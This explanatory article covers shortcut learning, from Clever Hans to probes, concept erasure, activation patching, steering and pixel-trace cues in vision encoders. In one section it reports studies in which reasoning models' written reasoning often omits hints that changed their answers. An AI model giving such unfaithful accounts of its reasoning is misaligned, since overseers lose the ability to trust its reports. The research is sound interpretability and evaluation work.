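# Do AI Models' Shortcuts Come from Pretrained Representations or from Their Reasoning?

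## What is a shortcut, and where in a model could it arise?

In shortcut learning, a model gets right answers from something that usually accompanies the answer instead of from what makes the answer right. Artificial intelligence researchers still sometimes name such models after Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic. When someone asked it for a sum, the horse tapped out the answer with a hoof, but it got the answer by watching the person who asked.

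In *Clever Hans* (English edition 1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described the tests that showed how the horse got its answers. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in its ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the totals, Hans got 29 of 31. With large blinders on, Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when it could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when it could. Hans was responding to head movements. Questioners unknowingly bent forward a little to watch the hoof and jerked their heads up slightly at the right tap. Pfungst then gave the signal at wrong answers. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results.

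*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. A decision rule is whatever relates a model's inputs to its answers. An overfitted rule fits the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut works on both, and fails only when the test data differ systematically from the training data, while the intended rule still works on such data.

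Their demonstration used a small network that sorted pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the layout changed, so it had learned position rather than shape. Both position and shape fit the training pictures, so the network had no way to learn from them which one people wanted it to use. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller.

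Shape is the core feature in this task, the property of the input that determines the right answer. Position is the cue, the property the shortcut relies on. Test cases in which the cue points to a wrong answer form a conflict set, as Pfungst's late head movements did for the horse. Photographs contain many cues, so an image model that has mostly seen cows on grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Text contains them too. The review *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) describes models that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and that tended to answer "contradiction" whenever the input contained a word such as "never" or "no".

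Some authors also use "shortcut" for a quicker method that is valid, such as adding the numbers from 1 to 100 by making 50 pairs that each sum to 101. This differs from shortcut learning because the method doesn't depend on an accidental correlation that a conflict set could break.

### From training to answer

A language model acquires its behaviour in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes its output, until it predicts text well across a very large collection. They can then train this base model to follow instructions and suit human preferences, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. Developers may also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of one task, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Image models are also commonly pretrained and fine-tuned.

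A user of the finished model gives it a prompt. The prompt wording is the phrasing and format of the instruction, and the rest of the prompt is content, such as a question or a picture. The content may also include a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. That remark is a cue in the content, and it can stay the same while the prompt wording changes.

The model turns the prompt into activations, long lists of numbers that it transforms layer by layer. Its representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations that encodes the input there. In a vision-language model, which takes images and answers in text, a vision encoder first turns the image into a representation and passes it to the language model. A readout is whatever turns a representation into an answer. In an image classifier it is the final layer, and in a language model it is the later layers. Researchers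 can also attach their own readout, such as a probe, a small classifier they train on frozen representations to see what information they can decode.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for computing the next. The reasoning is post-hoc if the answer was already determined before the model wrote the steps and the steps don't affect it.

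A shortcut could arise at any point along this route. The vision encoder may lose the core feature. The representation may contain both the core feature and the cue, while the readout gives more weight to the cue. A written step may also introduce the cue, or one phrasing of the instruction may trigger a shortcut that another does not.

### Encoded, used and mentioned

A model can encode a cue without using it, and it can use a cue without mentioning it. Each claim needs its own evidence.

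A model encodes a cue if someone could recover the cue from the model's representation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One internal unit holds i + j, another holds k, and a third holds i + j + k. The output copies the third unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the first unit would recover i + j perfectly, but changing that unit would not affect the network's answer.

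Networks that learn from data also behave this way. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the models' representations with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses.

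In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features a probe relies on also affect a model's answers. They used a probe that detects whether a statement is true, split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of component features, and deleted small sets of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's own true-or-false output flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Deleting equally sized sets that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random sets flipped 1%. When they repeated the test on five resamples of the data, the difference between the first two groups shrank to 10.5% against 5.9%. Their probe detected truth rather than a shortcut cue, but a probe for a cue may also pick up features that don't affect the model's answer.

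To show that a model uses a cue, researchers have to change either the cue in the input or the model's internal representation of it, then check whether the answer changes. One way to change the representation is steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations.

Whether a model uses a cue and whether it mentions the cue are separate questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models and added hints to the prompts, such as a user's suggested answer. Among cases where a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier measurements he cites were lower, at 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rates depend on who or what judges an acknowledgement, and Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall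 figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. Even allowing for that difference, the absence of a mention does not show that a hint had no effect. A mention does not prove use either, since a model can bring up a hint and then disregard it.

### A worked example

The difference between encoding and using a feature comes down to a little arithmetic. Suppose that the right answer is always +1 or −1, each half the time. The core feature c always equals the right answer. The cue s also takes the values +1 and −1, and it agrees with the right answer in 95% of training cases. The representation is the pair (c, s), and the readout gives the answer

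sign(w_c · c + w_s · s),

where w_c and w_s are positive weights.

Let w_c be 1 and w_s be 2. When c and s agree, the answer is right. When c is +1 and s is −1, the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, and the answer is wrong. Because s has the larger weight, the model always answers s. It scores 95% in training, 50% on test cases where the cue is right half the time, and 0% on the conflict set. Swapping the weights makes the model answer c, which is always right, without changing the representation.

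If a model's representation lacks c altogether, its readout can use only s. When s gives no information about the right answer, no readout can exceed 50% accuracy.

| Representation | Readout | Training cases | Cue uninformative | Conflict set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and s | w_s larger | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| c and s | w_c larger | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| s only | answers s | 95% | 50% | 0% |

The top and bottom rows have identical scores, so the answers alone cannot distinguish a model that ignores the core feature from one that never encoded it. The difference matters because changing the readout's weights fixes only the first. Scores on the conflict set alone can also mislead. A readout with access only to s could score 100% there by answering the opposite of s, but it would then get only 5% of the training cases right. Testing on cases with an uninformative cue detects this strategy.

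Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied a real counterpart using Waterbirds, a set of composite images that show a land bird or a water bird against a background of land or water. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. A network they trained on these images had 73.8% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network had 93.7% accuracy on its worse class of bird. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the backgrounds, which retraining the last layer alone can largely correct. The network's score for a whole image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the formula. Unlike c and s, real birds and backgrounds vary by degree,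 so the network still got many mismatched images right.

The arithmetic doesn't explain why training would give the cue the larger weight, when giving it the smaller weight makes fewer mistakes even on the training cases. Real networks first have to learn to extract their features, and cues are often easier to extract. Du and colleagues describe reading-comprehension models that picked up a shortcut within the first few training iterations, which then affected their search for better features. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works.

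### Where a shortcut acts and when the model acquired it

Pfungst separated the question of what made Hans stop tapping from the question of how the horse had learned to respond that way. His experiments established that Hans stopped when he saw a head move. Pfungst discussed the learning in a separate chapter. Von Osten had rewarded correct counts with carrots. During the lessons the wooden pins, counting balls and spoken numbers kept changing, but von Osten always moved at the final tap, so Hans got a carrot when he stopped at that movement. Pfungst had not watched the lessons, so this part of his account is a reconstruction, and the experimental findings would stand even if it were wrong.

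In models, too, the place where a shortcut acts is separate from the stage at which the model acquired it. The place is a point in the computation, such as the representation or the readout, and the stage is a period of training. Ravichander and colleagues trained sentence models that started from pretrained word vectors. When they started from random word vectors instead, the accuracy of the tense probe on one model dropped from 82% to 61%. Most of the tense information the probe could recover therefore came from the earlier pretraining of the word vectors, and much less came from the task on which the sentence models trained.

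Later training can also create shortcuts. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on a shortcut-prone set of stories about what characters believe. Training raised accuracy on stories of the same kind, but the models failed on questions with more layers of belief, such as what one character thinks that another thinks. This happened with both imitation training and reinforcement learning. An AI judge also rated the trained models' written reasoning lower than reasoning produced without that training.

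Removing a shortcut gives only weak evidence about which stage of training produced it. If new weights in the readout remove the shortcut, the readout was one place where it acted, but the old weights may have come from pretraining, fine-tuning or both. To identify the stage, researchers have to compare the model before and after a period of training, or repeat the training with different data.

### Representation and reasoning are not rivals

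A shortcut may not come from the representation or the reasoning alone, because each affects the other. The model computes every written step from its activations, and each step then becomes input that changes later activations. A bad written step therefore has a cause inside the network and may have further effects there.

A model's written reasoning can add information that was not available at the start. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) compares the accuracy of probes on a model's initial representation of a problem with the accuracy of the model's final answer. The probes did far better than guessing, so a good deal of information was present before the model wrote its first step. On difficult tasks, however, the final answers of strong reasoning models were more accurate than the probes. Some of that gap may be due to weak probes, which can miss information that is present.

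Models can also reason, or skip the reasoning, without writing any steps. To name the capital of the country where a particular tower stands, a model might internally retrieve the country and then its capital, or it might hold a direct link from the tower to the city. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, connects such direct links to failures of knowledge editing, in which researchers alter a fact stored in the model's weights. If they edited the tower's stored location to another country, a model with the direct link could still name the old capital.

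Experiments can show which changes alter a model's behaviour. Researchers can change the weights, the activations, the written steps or the wording of the prompt, or they can remove the cue itself. For example, *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts a piece of reasoning as a shortcut if its answer passes while a hint or loophole is present but fails once it is removed. This test shows that the model uses the cue, but not where the shortcut arises. To locate it, researchers have to leave the cue in place and change something that comes after it, such as the activations or the written steps. If they rewrite the step that mentions the hint and the answer stays the same, the answer did not depend on that step. If the answer changes, the shortcut depended on the written reasoning, even though the network's internal computation produced that reasoning. Sometimes changing either the activations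 or the text is enough to change the answer, in which case the shortcut has no single location.

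## How can researchers find a shortcut inside a model?

A model may answer B because the user said the answer is B. To find this shortcut, researchers can run the model on many questions with and without such a remark and record the activations at a chosen layer. Some tools only analyze these recordings, and others change the activations so that researchers can check whether the answer changes.

### Linear probes

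A linear probe takes a representation h and computes a probability for each possible label:

softmax(Ah + b).

Ah + b gives one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers train only the matrix A and the vector b, using inputs with known labels (here, remark or no remark), and then measure the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

High accuracy suggests that the layer encodes the remark, but the probe is also a trained model, and some of its accuracy may come from its own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task to measure this. They first probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45, so that every "dog" had the same meaningless tag. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each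 word and memorising its tag.

They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe memorised the control task so well that its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo.

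A simpler control shuffles the labels among the inputs. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, a 2021 test of what language models encode about geography, did this ten times and averaged the results. But shuffling can miss a confound. If remarks appear mostly in long prompts, a probe that detects only length will do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones, so it will look selective. Shuffling only among prompts of equal length solves this, because the control probe can then use length too.

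Selectivity is better for comparing probes than for measuring how much a model encodes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation contains nothing about random labels. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task that assigns random tags to words. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

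### Difference-of-means directions

Researchers can also look for a cue without training a probe. They average the representations of group A (prompts with the remark) and of group B (prompts without it), and take the direction from one average to the other:

d = (μ_A − μ_B) / ‖μ_A − μ_B‖.

Here μ_A and μ_B are the two averages, and dividing by the length of their difference gives d a length of 1. A new input with representation h has the score h · d, which measures how far h lies along d.

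AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well the scores separate the groups. If every input in group A is paired with every input in group B, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the input from A has the higher score, with ties counted as half. For example, if the scores in A are 5, 4 and 2 and those in B are 3, 1 and 0, the input from A scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't require a threshold between the groups.

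Researchers can also measure selectivity with AUROC. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only the position. The control therefore shuffled labels only within each position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes still scored an average of 0.284 AUROC higher than the control.

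A difference of means picks up everything that differs between the groups on average. In the earlier worked example, the core feature c and the cue s agreed in 95% of training cases. The average representation is (0.9, 1) when s is +1 and (−0.9, −1) when s is −1. The resulting direction is about (0.67, 0.74), so nearly half of the supposed cue direction is the core feature. If researchers instead use a set in which c and s agree half the time, the direction is (0, 1), the cue alone.

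### Erasing a concept

If a model uses a cue, removing the cue from its activations should change its answers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this with grammatical properties in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label, then had BERT predict words from the altered representations.

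When BERT's input included the words it had to predict, it got 94.1% of them right. Deleting the directions in its representations that encoded 12 broad parts of speech lowered this to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information.

Phrase boundaries gave a different result. A probe predicted whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common label. But erasing this information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after, so the computation after the erasure didn't depend on it. Layers before the erasure may have used it. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure.

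The random control matters because this method can delete most of a representation. To erase grammatical relations between words, it removed 738 of 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions also lowered it, to 12.3%.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that makes the smallest possible change. It rests on a proof about linear classifiers with the usual kinds of training objective: they can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same mean representation. The method makes the means equal with the formula

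r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall mean. W rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two groups, this removes a single direction. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that removing the difference-of-means direction is a special case of LEACE, for activations that already have a mean of zero and equal, uncorrelated variance.

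The choice of method can change the conclusion. The LEACE paper repeated the part-of-speech test on BERT one layer at a time. The older method removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11.

Even LEACE leaves information that a nonlinear readout could use. If it erases s from the training cases of the worked example, the pair (c, s) becomes (c − 0.9s, 0). The readout that always followed the cue now follows c, and its score on the conflict set rises from 0% to 100%, which shows that it had been using s. But the first number is 0.1 or −0.1 when c and s agree, and 1.9 or −1.9 when they conflict, so a nonlinear rule could recover s every time. That number has a mean of zero for both values of s, yet it predicts s with an AUROC of 0.90. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that equalizing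 the means doesn't remove all the information measured by AUROC. If answers stay the same after erasure, the later layers may be using what was left.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one, and see how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for other layers and positions shows where in the model information about the landmark affects the output. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the patch doesn't change those properties.

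To study a shortcut, researchers need two prompts that differ only in the cue. For example, the user might suggest answer B in one prompt and answer C in the other. If copying an activation from the B run into the C run makes the model answer B, that activation was sufficient to change the answer. If copying an activation from the C run into the B run stops the model from answering B, the activation it replaced was necessary for that answer.

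The two directions can give different results. Suppose the model answers B only if two components both carry the suggestion. Copying just one into the C run has no effect, but replacing either one in the B run stops the model from answering B. If either component is enough by itself, copying one into the C run produces B, but replacing just one in the B run has no effect. Some models also have backup components that become active when another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a component can be important even if replacing it has only a small effect.

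A recommended measure is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers, because it registers partial effects. A patch that only damages the model can also change this difference by lowering one answer's score, so researchers should check each score separately. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that different measures and ways of altering the prompt could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

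Patching can also find information that a probe misses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image model to count black shapes and compared the two methods. The model cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector for each. In the last layers, probes on the vectors of patches that contained shapes recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those vectors did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but replacing the shape's vector in a one-shape image with the same shape's vector from a two-shape image made the model answer two.

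A failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent. The information may be spread over several positions, or averaging over positions may have blurred it. It may also be encoded nonlinearly. For example, if a representation contains two binary values, c and s, no linear rule can tell in all four combinations whether they agree. Elazar and colleagues assume that a model can't use a property if a probe for it performs at chance, but that holds only if the probe can extract everything the later layers can.

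### Steering

In steering, researchers replace the representation h with

h′ = h + αd.

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. To test the cue direction from the opening example, researchers would add it while the model processes prompts without a remark and count how often the model gives the answer that a remark would have suggested. They would then repeat the test with random directions of the same length, since a large enough push in any direction can change an answer.

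In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA-Next, an open vision-language model. They computed a difference of means for each of 50 random pairs of image categories and added it to the activations at the image's positions. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. Directions derived from the category names did no better than random ones.

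An AI judge rated how far each description had moved towards the new category and how coherent it was. The coherence rating is necessary because a model that produces nonsense has also changed its answer. Tiwari and colleagues, who flipped some of a model's true-or-false answers by deleting probe features, made a similar check and found that the model still always answered "True" or "False". In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and 4 flipped the other way. The deletions gave control over the answer but did not make the model more accurate.

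A direction in a model's activations that separates groups almost perfectly may still be useless for steering the model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe with at least 99.9% accuracy at every layer of BAGEL, a model that handles both images and text, but changing the activations along the probe's direction had no selective effect on the answers. The same kind of change worked in Chameleon-7B, where the probe was just as accurate.

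Successful steering shows that adding a direction to a model's activations is enough to change its answer, but not that the model normally uses that direction to get its answer. The added vector may produce activations that no real prompt would.

### Activations outside their normal range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example of how this can happen. Their network classifies inputs as A or B, and any active unit in its second layer produces the answer A. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. The researchers added the difference between the A and B group means to two B inputs, and the network then classified both as A. One activated the first unit, as a natural A input might. The other activated only the third, so the network reached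 the expected answer by a route it never uses on natural inputs.

They also measured activations in real models and found that common interventions, including adding a difference of means, moved the activations away from their natural distribution. This shift can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it matters when the claim is about how the model normally works.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often such a hidden route explains a result. They gave four language models extra routes that stayed inactive on every test prompt, so they could switch the routes off and see which interventions depended on them. Methods that search for a direction producing the desired answer often found the added routes. On a pronoun task, 81% to 100% of one search method's successes went through three of the four kinds of route.

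Ordinary interventions on the unmodified models looked much safer. At most 0.8% of successes from patching, adding a difference of means or unrestricted searching relied on later units being outside their normal range. The check for this caught 80% to 94% of planted cases in which individual units left their normal range. But it caught at most 2.6% of planted cases in which every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

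Distance from natural activations was a poor warning sign. On the pronoun task, successes through the added routes were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, by two standard distance measures. Researchers can reduce the risk by using the smallest α that works. They can also steer along the curve that natural activations follow instead of in a straight line, as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does.

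### What did pretraining supply?

Probes, erasure, patching and steering all examine a finished model, so they can locate a shortcut but can't show when the model learned it. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early protocol for separating what a model learns in pretraining from what it learns in fine-tuning. The paper tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining data, on eight reasoning tasks.

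One study began with zero-shot tests, in which the model gets no training on the task. In one test, the model had to fill the blank in a sentence comparing a 21-year-old with a 35-year-old, choosing "younger" or "older". The large version of RoBERTa got 98% right, while the large version of BERT got 50%, the same as guessing. RoBERTa's success must have come from pretraining, since it had no other training. BERT's failure is harder to interpret, because the phrasing of the sentence may have caused it.

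The authors therefore trained the models on increasing numbers of examples, from 62 up to 4,000, and plotted accuracy at each step. In most tasks they kept the representations fixed and trained only the part that turns them into an answer. A model that needs few examples probably had useful representations already. They compared these learning curves with three controls:

- a baseline that had ready-made vectors for single words but no pretraining on whole sentences
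- inputs with almost all the words removed, such as two ages and a blank
- inputs with nonsense in place of the key words

If a model learns just as fast under these conditions, its pretrained knowledge of language doesn't explain its success. Removing the words lowered RoBERTa's score by an average of 51 points on the age task, but by 5 points on a task about whether something is "always", "sometimes" or "never" true. On the second task, the best pretrained model reached 57% and the baseline 56%, so the models had learned most of the task during fine-tuning.

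The zero-shot tests also exposed a shortcut. RoBERTa compared ages correctly 76% of the time when the sentence gave years of birth. Accuracy fell to 12% when the years in the same sentence were replaced with numbers typical of ages, such as 21 and 35. A person born in year 21 is older than one born in year 35, but the model treated the numbers as ages. The model had not been fine-tuned, so it had acquired the shortcut in pretraining.

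### Which experiment supports which claim?

Each experiment supports its claim only alongside a suitable control.

| Claim | Weakest experiment that supports it | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The layer encodes the cue | A probe or difference-of-means direction separates new inputs with and without the cue | Random or shuffled labels, with the core feature balanced across the groups |
| The model uses the cue | Changing only the cue in the input changes the answer | An equally large change to the input that leaves the cue alone |
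| The model uses the cue's encoding at this layer | Erasing the cue there, or patching in activations from a run without it, changes the answer | Erasing equally many random directions, or patching from a run with the same cue |
| The activations are sufficient to change the answer | Patching them into a run without the cue, or steering along the cue direction, produces the answer the cue suggests | A random direction of equal strength, and a check that the output stays coherent |

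## Do pretrained vision models learn shortcuts?

Image encoders produce no written reasoning, and many take no prompt. If an encoder's classifications depend on a cue, the cause must be in its representation or its readout.

Most of the experiments here use two kinds of encoder. Supervised encoders learn to classify pictures, usually from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from captioned pictures from the internet. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training moves each picture's representation closer to its own caption's and away from those of other captions.

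### Traces of cameras and file formats

JPEG compression leaves faint patterns in a photograph's pixels that depend on the quality setting, and lenses and sensors leave others. People rarely notice these patterns. Researchers already knew that encoders register them, but not why. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) attributes this to the training data. For example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so the patterns left by the lens are a clue to the subject.

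They use three measures. Metadata prediction is how accurately a linear probe predicts the JPEG setting, camera maker or a similar property from the frozen representation. Semantic prediction is how accurately a nearest-neighbour readout identifies what the picture shows from the same representation. The readout finds the labelled pictures with the most similar representations and uses their labels to make its prediction.

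Semantic distraction tests whether the traces interfere with that identification. In one condition, the labelled pictures of the right category have the same compression setting as the test picture, and all other pictures have a different one. In the other condition, the pictures of the wrong categories share the test picture's setting. The score is the gap between the two accuracies:

|A_right − A_wrong|.

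An encoder that ignored compression would score 0. A similar test for cameras uses photographs from phones and digital cameras, and varies whether the wrong candidates come from the same type of camera as the test picture. Metadata prediction tests whether the representation encodes a trace, while the distraction tests show whether a readout uses that trace.

To measure how closely JPEG settings and image categories go together in the training data, the researchers used Cramér's V. It is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when the link is as strong as it can be:

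V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1))).

Here χ² measures how far the counts of each combination are from what we would expect if the properties were unrelated, n is the number of images, and k is the number of categories or the number of settings, whichever is smaller. V was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000. Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k predicted metadata better and were more easily distracted. But the two collections also differ in size and in the categories they cover, so we can't determine the cause from this comparison.

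### Changing the correlation in the training data

Stojnić and colleagues therefore set the correlation themselves. They combined 11 JPEG quality levels with two ways of storing colour to get 22 compression settings, and randomly assigned one setting to each ImageNet-1k category. They then recompressed every training picture, using its category's setting with probability p and a randomly chosen setting otherwise. V was roughly equal to p. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, for each of seven values of p.

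At p = 0, the probe predicted the JPEG setting barely better than chance. Its accuracy rose with p, as did distraction. Weak correlations had no noticeable effect on object recognition in ordinary test pictures, but strong ones made it worse. When the test pictures were recompressed by the same rule as the training pictures, strong correlations improved recognition, because the network had learned to use compression as evidence about the object.

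Raising p also made the encoder better at detecting resizing, camera maker and aperture, even though none of these was tied to the categories in the experiment. The network had apparently learned to preserve fine pixel detail in general. Assigning image sizes to the categories instead of JPEG settings gave the same pattern, and so did repeating the JPEG experiment with vision transformers, a different type of network.

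Probes at five depths of the ResNet-50 show where this happens. After two blocks of layers, every version of the network encoded the traces well. Probe accuracy then fell in the deepest blocks of a network trained on the original pictures, but kept rising in one trained with a strong correlation. Early layers pick up compression patterns regardless of the training data, but the data affects whether later layers discard them.

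The researchers then tested caption training. About 40 million pictures in Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, still have camera information. The researchers automatically sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures each. The first was a random sample, with a V of 0.255 between topic and camera settings. The second included only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of camera settings, which raised V to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166.

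They trained new encoders on each set with CLIP's objective. The set with the strongest correlation consistently produced the most distraction and the worst recognition of image content, while the set with the weakest produced the best recognition and usually the least distraction. Metadata prediction followed no clear pattern, so the amount of camera information a probe could recover was a poor guide to how much that information interfered.

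Only the training data differed between these runs, so they show when the encoder acquired the shortcut. Training on human labels or captions does not prevent an encoder from learning it. However, most of the correlations in the JPEG experiment were far stronger than the natural one, and the natural effects are small. For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a distraction score of 2.7 points for JPEG settings.

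### Removing the traces

Stojnić and colleagues reduced the effect in two ways. During training, they randomly blurred pictures, shifted their colours or turned them grey, which makes fine pixel patterns less reliable. For encoders that were already trained, they froze the network and added one linear layer after it. They trained a probe to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output, and trained the layer to make the probe fail while keeping its output close to the original representation.

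| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k | JPEG setting predicted | Object recognised | Distraction: JPEG | Distraction: resizing | Distraction: camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.3% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Blur, colour and grey | 30.7% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added linear layer | 31.2% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Guessing among the six JPEG settings would be right about 17% of the time. With the added layer, a probe could still predict the setting much more accurately than that, but distraction by JPEG settings had fallen by 70%, so they had much less influence on which pictures counted as similar. The layer learned only from JPEG settings, but it also reduced distraction by resizing and camera type.

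Sensitivity to pixel traces can also be useful, since encoders trained with strong JPEG correlations were better at telling AI-generated pictures from real ones. But training on generated pictures didn't remove the sensitivity. An encoder trained on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion was about as sensitive to metadata as one trained on photographs, even though the generated pictures were all saved with the same JPEG settings. Stable Diffusion had probably reproduced traces from the pictures it was trained on.

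### Text and people in the picture

Encoders also pick up cues that anyone can see. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for them in encoders that learn without category labels. They measured the similarity of two pictures as the dot product of their representations,

y = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩,

and used a method called BiLRP to divide this score among pairs of image regions, one from each picture. The method works backwards through the network, layer by layer, and assigns each pair a share of the similarity.

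In one case, the researchers trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays using the representations of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. Its accuracy on test scans was 88.6%, averaged equally over the two classes. It correctly classified all 45 scans from one source, a US government collection of negative cases, but flagged 40% of the 25 negative scans from the other source as COVID-19. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented positive scans as similar because of text printed on them.

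This shortcut may have come from both the encoder and the classifier's training data. Text played a large role in the encoder's representation. In the training data, every positive scan came from one source and nearly all the negative scans came from the other, so any feature that identified the source would have helped the classifier tell positive scans from negative ones.

Some general-purpose encoders have similar problems. CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a text logo in the corner. Pasting the logo onto every picture in a set of eight truck types lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, were almost unaffected, but in pictures of fish they responded to the people holding the fish. On a balanced set of pictures that all contained people, their accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and from 83.1% to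 75.6%, respectively. A supervised network also lost 2 points on this set, so some of the drop may come from harder pictures.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences more to the training objective than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two random crops come from the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough for that. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text in a picture helps. The JPEG experiments, which changed the data but kept the objective the same, are compatible with this explanation, because a cue has to be in the data before the objective can make it useful to learn.

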